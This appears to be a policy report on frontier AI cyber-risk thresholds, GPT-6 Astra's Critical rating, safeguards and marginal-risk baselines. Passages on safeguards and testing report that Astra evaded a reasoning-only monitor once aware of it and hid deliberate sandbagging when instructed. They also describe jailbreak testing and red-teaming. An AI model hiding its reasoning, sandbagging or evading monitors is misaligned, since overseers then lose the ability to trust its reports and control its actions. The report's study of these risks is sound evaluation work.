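Jackson and colleagues also think that most companies either leave the baseline for uplift unclear or compare new models with existing AI. They worry that this comparison makes growing danger look like normal progress. If each of four successive models gave attackers 20% more help than the one before, none might seem to add a material amount, but together they would slightly more than double the help available (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

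Amazon's threshold has this weakness because it counts only help beyond what other public research and tools provide. Google DeepMind avoids it by measuring uplift against a world without generative AI. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline when choosing which risks to track, and names the same year in its High threshold for biology, but its High threshold for cyber contains no date.

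Google DeepMind sets its threshold against a fixed baseline, but its decision to release a model depends partly on what competitors offer, which changes over time. If another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single company, but if every company follows it, the one with the weakest safeguards can lower the standard for the rest.

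As a partial remedy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk of a kind its policy covers, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report if a comparison with other companies plays a major part in a decision to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high. The policy has no cyber threshold, so it does not guarantee the same treatment for hacking.

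The fifth and last criticism is that companies often don't specify what they are assessing. Jackson and colleagues ask whether a claim that a model can automate attacks on hardened targets assumes a novice or an expert user. An expert can combine the model with other tools and correct its mistakes, so tests without an expert may underestimate the risk.

OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to a "tool-augmented" model, and Google DeepMind tries to test models with the software, computing power and other additions that real users are likely to give them. Neither specifies how skilled the user is, and OpenAI's High threshold does not either. The term "small organizations" in OpenAI's compliance framework could mean anything from a few amateurs to a professional ransomware gang. Two evaluators could test the same model, one with students and the other with experienced hackers, and reach opposite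 conclusions about whether it removes a bottleneck.

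## How tested models were judged against the thresholds

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The rating was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definite proof that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, received the same rating.

After a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, the next level up. It gathered more evidence and concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra.

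Under a precautionary rating, a model is treated as having reached a threshold unless there is enough evidence that it hasn't. This makes sense when tests are unreliable, but it means that a rating doesn't always show that a model reached the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was rated "High" because it might have reached that threshold, whereas Astra was rated "Critical" because it was found to have done so.

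### The evidence for Critical

A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it satisfies either of two clauses. The first covers zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, and the second covers new kinds of attack. OpenAI paraphrases the first clause when it explains its verdict on Astra, and most of the evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bears on that clause. OpenAI explicitly links only the expert-led assessments to a clause, so the other entries in the last column are interpretations.

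| Test | Task | Result | Clause it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Write exploits for 41 known browser flaws | Astra 100% | First, in part |
| Newer internal set | Write exploits for 20 recent browser flaws | Astra far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol | First, in part |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how finished programs function | Astra 99.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%, with four tries | Neither directly |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses internally | Astra 10, GPT-5.6 Sol 1 | First |
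| Expert-led assessments | Find and exploit zero-days in a browser and an operating system | Astra succeeded against both | First |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | Astra 86 of 226, GPT-5.6 Sol 34 | First |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks | Astra 9 of 10, GPT-5.6 Sol 6 | Second, in part |

The perfect score on ExploitBench shows that the model can write exploits for known flaws, but not that it can find flaws or exploit them reliably. The test gives the model known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks. A model that succeeded in only half its attempts would still succeed at least once on 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of the flaws.

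OpenAI also suspects contamination, meaning Astra may have learned about the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that were made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found and exploited two zero-days that were not part of the test. These are better evidence for the threshold's first clause than the test score is.

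The expert-led assessments come closest to what the first clause describes. OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack hardened versions of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but gave it no ideas or direction. Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against that release. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

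Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber ability, got more mixed results. In its FrontierCyber tests, Astra found zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and they may have given Astra different amounts of time and computing power. Even so, the published evidence that Astra can break "many" hardened critical systems comes mainly from one browser and one operating system, which OpenAI does not name because some users may not have patched them. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution by applying stricter safeguards than its policy required.

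Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks scores down by difficulty, and the results are hard to convert into estimates of risk. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Murray and colleagues' method assumes that a model able to solve a hard task can also solve the easier ones, but Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy.

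In September there was less evidence for the second clause. CyScenarioBench requires a model to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes over a long attack. Astra's average success rate on it was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark tests persistence, but not whether Astra can devise a new strategy.

A December result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fits the second clause better. AISI's Zero Energy range simulates a company network with strong security controls. Unlike many test ranges, it has no weakness planted for the attacker to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra models had to find routes the designers had not intended, though these were not necessarily new kinds of attack.

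### Why OpenAI could release a Critical model

Under OpenAI's policy, a model is acceptable if the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough. The policy sets no maximum level of cyber ability, so the same model can go from unacceptable to acceptable if its safeguards improve.

OpenAI's leaders judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, based partly on an internal report. The public version is a summary because the full report contains details that could help attackers.

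The summary names three catastrophic scenarios that the safeguards have to prevent:

- someone develops an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely used system
- someone disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- someone breaks into international financial systems, with consequences in the billions of dollars

The first scenario is close to the worm that Halstead and Righetti model. The third has a lower threshold than OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. It considers both small and well-resourced operations.

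The summary gives no probability for any scenario and no estimate of expected damage, with or without safeguards. OpenAI therefore has to use its own judgement to decide whether it has reduced its product's risk "sufficiently". It also made that judgement quickly. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August, but only 27 days passed between its first warning and the release.

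The rating soon applied to cheaper models. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost alternative to Astra, and rated it High. Eight weeks later it launched the next generation, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are rated Critical in cybersecurity. The framework has no level above Critical, so the ratings cannot reflect further growth in ability. The decision to release these models depends entirely on the safeguards.

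### How well the safeguards worked

Comparing Astra's results under two kinds of access shows most clearly what the safeguards do. Vetted defenders can use Astra through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, whose "Daybreak Blue" setting allows more security work. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for an exploit that proves a flaw is real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised practice attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

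These figures are partial evidence about the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, a factor that Murray and colleagues left out of their formula. They come from tasks meant to represent defensive work, whereas a criminal might disguise a request, split it into harmless-looking pieces or take over a vetted user's account. OpenAI's threat model includes all three tactics.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. Part of that gap arises because OpenAI chose prompts that had worked against its earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker that was not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar jailbreaks.

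The 91.5% refusal rate in this test covers only the model's own refusals, which would be weak protection by themselves. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. In the released product, separate classifiers also check conversations and block dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep trying.

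OpenAI also tested these layers together. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies, which knew more about how the safeguards worked than an ordinary user would, also tried to break them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which required it to unlock a good deal of forbidden help without making the model much less capable. They may still have found narrower weaknesses. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some jailbreaks that work across many requests, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

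The safeguards also have to stop Astra from causing harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI monitors the model's written reasoning and actions, and can pause its work. The monitoring runs while the model works, so harm can occur before a pause. It also doesn't cover every way of connecting to Astra.

This kind of monitoring may also be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor with access to only Astra's reasoning missed many of the attacks once Astra knew about the monitor, but one with access to Astra's actions as well caught all of them. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That ability could help Astra evade monitoring,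 although AISI did not test whether it would.

### Restricted access at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic arrived at a similar arrangement without a cyber threshold, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April. By then, AISI had tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that takes a human professional about 20 hours. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had access to them.

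It is unclear how OpenAI's levels would apply to that result. One part of the High definition requires "reasonably hardened" targets, which a weakly defended network is not, but the exploits Mythos wrote for Firefox might have satisfied another part. Anthropic could restrict the model without settling this question.

Since June, Anthropic has released its most capable models in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 is open to everyone but passes questions on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic released the newest pair in November and, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), invites organisations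 with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic reports cyber results separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy tests. Its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) calls their overall cyber abilities the strongest of any model the company had released. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

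Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". This finding bears on OpenAI's second clause, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold that the opposite finding would have crossed, so readers can't tell what the company would have done in that case. Without its additional safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in one comparison, so its safety depends heavily on software outside the model.

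In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the early-warning alert threshold for the company's cyber level, but not the level itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) separates capability from safeguards much as OpenAI does. One chapter assesses the model against the cyber level, and another covers how well the safeguards resist misuse.

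Google followed Argon with Gemini 4 Carbon later that month. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in large programs, and that Google gave vetted defenders access first. Neither fact shows whether Carbon has reached the cyber level, which depends on how much expected harm a model adds. A benchmark does not measure that harm, and a company can restrict access to a model that is below its threshold.

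All three companies now offer vetted defenders more cyber help than they offer the public. In November, OpenAI also introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a separate model for security work that it provides through Daybreak.

### What the tests leave uncertain

Many test environments are easier than a real target. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the Zero Energy results measure the models' ability, not what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but defenders who noticed it might have shut it out.

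It is hard to say how much a watchful defender would change the outcome, but Irregular's narrower tests suggest the difference could be considerable. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% at avoiding detection.

The fastest Zero Energy run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, a small part of the $1,000 that RAND allows for an operation at OC1, the lowest level on its scale. If a comparable model became available without safeguards, the cost would do little to deter hobbyists from trying. Without waiting for a more realistic test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

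Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired two that it used to identify High models, because recent models solve nearly everything in them. Scores on ExploitBench have now reached the maximum, and Zero Energy can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, since both always succeed. A developer can still use such tests to confirm that a model has passed a certain point, but not to measure how far beyond it the model is.

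Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. OpenAI found that the public grading software for SEC-bench Pro could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw, which limited how high any model could score, so it used its own grading method. It also ran the May version of the benchmark, which later gained new tasks. Comparing OpenAI's result with Google's 88.2% would first require checking that both companies used the same tasks and grading.

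Other problems make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI notes that better instructions, further training, more time or different supporting software might bring out abilities that its tests of Astra missed. Researchers at Princeton found in 2025 that attackers can make a model considerably better at hacking after its release, even on a small budget. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't watch what people do with them or withdraw them. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a decision that the residual risk is acceptable still needs review as users find new ways to work with the model.

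A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment shows that Astra can hide sandbagging when instructed to, but not whether it tends to sandbag on its own. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

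Sandbagging and weak test methods can make a model look less capable than it is, so they give little reason to doubt a Critical rating like Astra's. They matter more when a company concludes that a model falls short of a threshold, as OpenAI did when it kept GPT-6 Sol at High and Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro. Contamination and undefended networks can make a model look more capable than it is, so they are reasons to doubt a finding that a model has crossed a threshold.

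## Which risk models should set the limit

A company can correctly judge that a model has crossed a threshold and still have put the threshold in the wrong place. Companies rarely publish their reasons for setting a threshold where they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, found that most do not explain why they cover some risks and leave out others. None publishes scores for the probability or severity of its risks.

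A full argument for limiting cyber capability needs five premises:

1. Attackers lack a certain ability, and an AI model would give it to them.
2. Some of the people who lack it would use it.
3. Defenders will not offset it in time.
4. The added damage would be large.
5. Society should not accept damage of that size.

If all five premises are true, a developer should not release a model with that ability unless safeguards keep it away from attackers. Halstead and Righetti's work on worms provides evidence for every premise except the one about acceptable damage, which they leave open. For other kinds of attack, some of the premises are much weaker.

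### Whether attackers lack the ability

The premise fits data-destroying worms well, because a very powerful exploit, which is scarce, seems to be most of what lone hackers are missing. Espionage and attacks on infrastructure require far more. A spy has to get into a network, stay hidden, find the documents that matter and take them out. An attacker who wants to break physical equipment also has to understand how it works.

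Much of the work in an operation like Stuxnet is not writing malware, so an AI model that wrote the malware for free would have saved only a small part of the total cost. Halstead and Righetti report that the malware cost between millions and tens of millions of dollars to develop. The head of the CIA at the time put the whole operation, including human spies and mock centrifuges for testing, at $1 billion to $2 billion.

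But AI models seldom get better at exploits alone. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen has an interest in this conclusion, because it is a defence contractor and the report urges the US government to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence. However, AISI's tests on simulated networks also support the conclusion. If one model has all the digital skills, the ability to write exploits no longer distinguishes worms from espionage so clearly.

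This objection broadens the premise more than it refutes it. Attackers who lacked five skills and get all five from one model still gain an ability they didn't have. The premise is weakest for physical sabotage, where an attacker may need an insider or a replica of the target, and for the most capable states, which can already do most of what a model would help them do.

### Whether anyone would use it

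The American Security Project, a think tank, estimates that around 90% of attempted attacks are made for financial gain. A worm that wipes data earns its author nothing, so it is reasonable to doubt that many people would release one.

The premise requires only a few willing attackers. If one professional hacker in 20,000 would release a destructive worm, a population of 100,000 would contain five such people, and the individual hackers of 1998 to 2005 show that the motive exists. But this reply depends on large numbers, so it is little help in judging the few states at the top of the scale, whose willingness Halstead and Righetti's respondents could not agree on.

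For fraud, extortion and espionage, willingness needs no argument, since criminals and states already do these things every day.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Attackers look for software flaws to exploit, and software companies look for them in the same way to fix them, so a model that helps one can help the other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative advantage between the two sides, and warns that tools built for defence can also speed up attacks.

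Scholars argued about whether cyber attackers or defenders have the advantage long before frontier AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for each side. Attackers need only one success, and they choose the victim and the moment. Defenders must keep their systems running reliably while they protect them, and they face more bureaucracy. But defenders also decide how their networks are built, can watch what happens inside them, and outnumber attackers.

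Lohn then considered how AI might change each argument, along with 48 other claims about cyber conflict, and listed 44 likely effects. Some help attackers and some help defenders, and he concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. He considers it more useful to ask how AI shifts the balance than which side is ahead. Halstead and Righetti add that the balance depends on the opponents, and is different for a small business facing a ransomware gang than for a government facing a foreign spy agency.

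The risk from worms depends heavily on how long users take to install patches. AI can help a company find a flaw and write the patch, but it does less to get millions of people to install it. Attackers can also study the patch to locate the flaw. In one test that Halstead and Righetti cite, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

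Data from 2008 to 2014 suggests that half of users took about 100 days to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of widely used software now do so within two weeks to three months, although they found no good recent data. During the attacks on Microsoft Exchange servers in 2021, owners had patched 80% of the servers after 10 days and more than 92% after 23 days. But if a flaw affected 10 million computers and 8% remained unpatched, an attacker could still reach 800,000, more than three times as many as WannaCry infected.

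Halstead and Righetti therefore expect better AI hacking to raise the risk from worms in the short term, two weeks to three months after a model's release. After 6 to 12 months, defenders may start to benefit as companies replace old software with versions that AI has checked before release. The longer-term outcome also depends on how much new software people write. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, mentions expert warnings that more than a tenth of AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities.

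The best evidence against the premise comes from Anthropic's decision to give defenders early access to Mythos. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large American technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, about two-thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%.

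The benefit also seems to have spread to other companies. Independent bug bounty researchers had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the favoured firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell partly because firms disclosed more flaws. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share halves. In Mosk's comparison with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but it doesn't show that attackers carried out fewer attacks. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches, the step that worries Halstead and Righetti most.

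More importantly, the study covers a period when defenders had Mythos and attackers, as far as anyone knows, did not. It therefore supports giving defenders a head start, but it can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

Other writers see the present as more dangerous. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. CSIS thinks AI could greatly strengthen American defences, but only if government and industry act quickly, and it expects severe vulnerability in the meantime. It worries especially about small businesses, local utilities and volunteers who maintain open-source software, none of whom resemble the firms Mosk studied.

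In October 2026, a wave of disclosures of critical flaws became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also suggests that the strain on emergency security teams may be a sign that the system is working. Disclosures are ambiguous evidence because a defender who finds and fixes a flaw also adds to the count.

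AI attackers are easy to notice, which gives defenders a near-term advantage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy. That advantage may be shrinking, because Astra avoided detection about half the time in Irregular's tests in September.

The premise is therefore plausible for the first months after a new ability appears, and for organisations that patch slowly. It justifies a delay or staged access better than a permanent ban. But if a much stronger model arrives every few months, a new period of danger can begin before the last one ends.

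### What to compare a model with

The size of the added damage depends on the baseline it is measured against. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI (for instance by assuming the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean.

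*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern as Jackson and colleagues, that a post-AI baseline hides growth in the total risk, and calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

Marginal risk can also look small when several companies take the same risk. Suppose three companies each release a model with an independent 50% chance of enabling a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. With only two of the models, it would be 75%, so each company could truthfully report that its model added only 12.5 percentage points. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection, arguing that the concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking.

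*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that by October 2025 at least six companies referred to competitors' models in their safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI argued at the time that strict safeguards achieve little if a rival's similar model has weaker ones. OpenAI also promised to say publicly if it relaxed its safeguards for this reason, and to stay more protective than the rival.

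Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply this reasoning reliably. A company has to judge the capabilities and safeguards of a rival's model when it has trouble judging those of its own. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Some of their objections are weaker for cyberattacks than for accidents. Bad medical advice does more harm the more people receive it, but a determined criminal will look for the least protected model and may need no other. Even so, two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

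Ignoring rival models can also do harm. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what was described in the threat report behind the decision. If that is right, the controls took a useful tool away from customers and defenders without denying attackers that ability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues more generally that an open model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. It would reserve the heaviest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, though it concedes that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm may follow.

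*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) usually favors marginal risk, the risk a model adds, for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. It recommends expressing marginal risk as an amount of harm instead of a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But it warns that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

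The two baselines suit different decisions. A company that wants to know what difference its own release would make has to measure risk against what attackers can already get. A government that wants to know whether AI as a whole has made cyberattacks too dangerous has to measure it against what attackers could get at a fixed date before the models in question existed. A company could publish risk estimates for both baselines, and the gap between them would show how much of the risk the industry had come to treat as normal. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least state which baseline they use, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

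### How long a restriction lasts

Any baseline that includes other models keeps changing, and it may change quickly. In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. According to CyberScoop, they expected hacking abilities like those of the leading American models to be broadly available within the year, despite companies' efforts to restrict them.

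The fastest route is through open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

By December, the agencies' forecast looked sound, at least for attacks on simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched Anthropic's restricted model on three new test ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) notes that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful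 attack cost about $42.

The gap may be wider for exploit writing, the skill that matters most for worms. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American test, an earlier Kimi model was far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench. That model is now out of date, so the comparison mainly shows that one skill can spread faster than another.

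Rescorla concludes that nobody can practically prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can turn to open models, and that policy should focus on the consequences of misuse. This is a serious objection to any capability limit that binds only some developers, but even a few months' delay is useful. If open models trail restricted ones by 4 to 7 months, that is longer than the two weeks to three months in which most users install a patch. But it barely reaches the 6 to 12 months that Halstead and Righetti think defenders need before AI-checked software starts to replace the old. A restriction can therefore give defenders enough time to fix known flaws, if they have access to the model and use the time, but probably not enough to replace the world's software.

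### Whether society should accept the damage

An AI model that would add billions of dollars in damage may still be worth releasing, because it might bring far larger benefits in medicine, science or defence. People already tolerate roughly $500 billion a year in cybercrime for the benefits of using computers. A limit based only on harm could block a model that leaves almost everyone better off.

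This objection defeats any claim that a particular dollar amount of damage is obviously too much, but it is weaker against having a limit at all. The benefits and the damage often fall on different people, and a hospital that loses its records to a worm gets no compensation from a company that used AI to write software more cheaply. The developer also usually has options between full release and no release. If safeguards or staged access would prevent most of the damage while keeping most of the benefit, the damage is hard to justify even when the benefits exceed it.

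According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, organisations in most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against predefined criteria for acceptable risk. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company that chooses a threshold has therefore judged how much damage is acceptable, whether or not it has published that judgement. Different risk models lead to different judgements because each focuses on a different kind of harm.

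### Four kinds of risk model

The candidates for setting the limit are models of rare catastrophes, growth in everyday crime, help for states, and unauthorised action by AI itself. The premises fit them unequally. The table is an interpretation of the evidence so far:

| Kind of risk | Do attackers lack the ability? | Would they use it? | Can defenders respond in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe, such as a worm | Mostly | Some lone hackers would | Probably not in the first weeks |
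| Everyday crime | No, AI makes it cheaper and easier | They already do | Partly, because losses build up gradually |
| Help for states | The most capable states have much of it | They spy constantly but seldom destroy | It depends on the target |
| Unauthorised action by AI | The model itself has it | It depends on the model's behaviour | The developer can isolate the model beforehand |

Rare catastrophes make the best basis for a capability threshold. Company frameworks already typically focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and California's law counts only single incidents. The main argument for this approach is that a worm could do most of its damage before society had time to respond, so precautions have to come before the release. Worms also depend on a fairly specific ability that a company can test for.

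A limit based only on catastrophes would miss most of what attackers do. It would also rest on very few cases, because much of the evidence comes from two worms that trace back to one leak. And a company can always define catastrophe so extremely that its current model could not cause one. Anthropic, which has no cyber threshold, sets the bar for catastrophic risk so high that a billion-dollar attack would not qualify.

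Jackson and colleagues and GovAI's report on the cost of ordinary crime both give such crime more weight, and most of SaferAI's nine scenarios describe crimes committed for money. Koessler and colleagues' point about heart attacks and sharks supports this emphasis. Halstead and Righetti's worm scenario roughly triples a small risk and adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year in damage, while a 20% rise in cybercrime would add about $100 billion. If the aim is to prevent the most damage, crime deserves at least as much attention as worms.

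Cybercrime is still a poor basis for a capability threshold, because there is no clear step to forbid. Criminals can already write phishing messages and negotiate ransoms, and AI gradually makes them more productive. Ordinary customers also want the abilities involved, such as writing persuasively and organising data, so a threshold low enough to prevent the rise in crime would catch almost every useful model. A ceiling on growth in losses would make more sense in principle, but cybercrime statistics are too uncertain to enforce one. For these harms, monitoring accounts and strengthening defences look more practical than holding back a model. A company that considered only crime could also overlook the risk of a worm, which adds little to average losses until one spreads.

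Governments have the strongest reasons to focus on threats from other states. The American executive order of June 2026, for example, relies on the NSA to decide which models it covers. CSIS warns that states could use AI against the financial sector, the electrical grid or conventional military forces. According to the American Security Project, 74% of state-sponsored attacks are motivated by espionage, and the other 26% aim to infiltrate and control infrastructure. A risk model that measures only economic losses would omit much of this harm.

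But a limit on public releases does little to stop a state that can steal a model, build its own or download an open-weight one such as Kimi. Better security for model weights addresses theft. Concern about rival states can also push governments towards more capability. Booz Allen, for example, wants the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch". Mosk points out that restricted access to Mythos left firms in China and Russia with weaker protection than their American competitors. Software from those countries is also used elsewhere, so its unfixed flaws can endanger people who have no part in the rivalry. A risk model that covers only states would also miss the many lone hackers, who account for much of the added risk from worms.

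Unauthorised action by AI needs a separate limit because it can happen before a company has released anything. OpenAI already guards against it, and CSIS wants government reviews of new models to cover dangerous misaligned behaviour as well as hacking ability. Comparisons with competitors are much less relevant here, because a rival's equally careless test does not reduce the risk that a company's own model will escape from a test and attack someone. Koessler and colleagues likewise limit their preference for marginal risk to existing dangers that AI makes worse, which they distinguish from new ones such as rogue AI.

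Such a limit can't rest on capability alone, since Astra is more capable at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol but behaved better in OpenAI's test of unauthorised attacks. A developer would have to set conditions for how the model behaves and how well the developer's systems contain it, and meet them before giving the model tools or internet access. Those conditions would not stop a well-behaved model from following a criminal's instructions.
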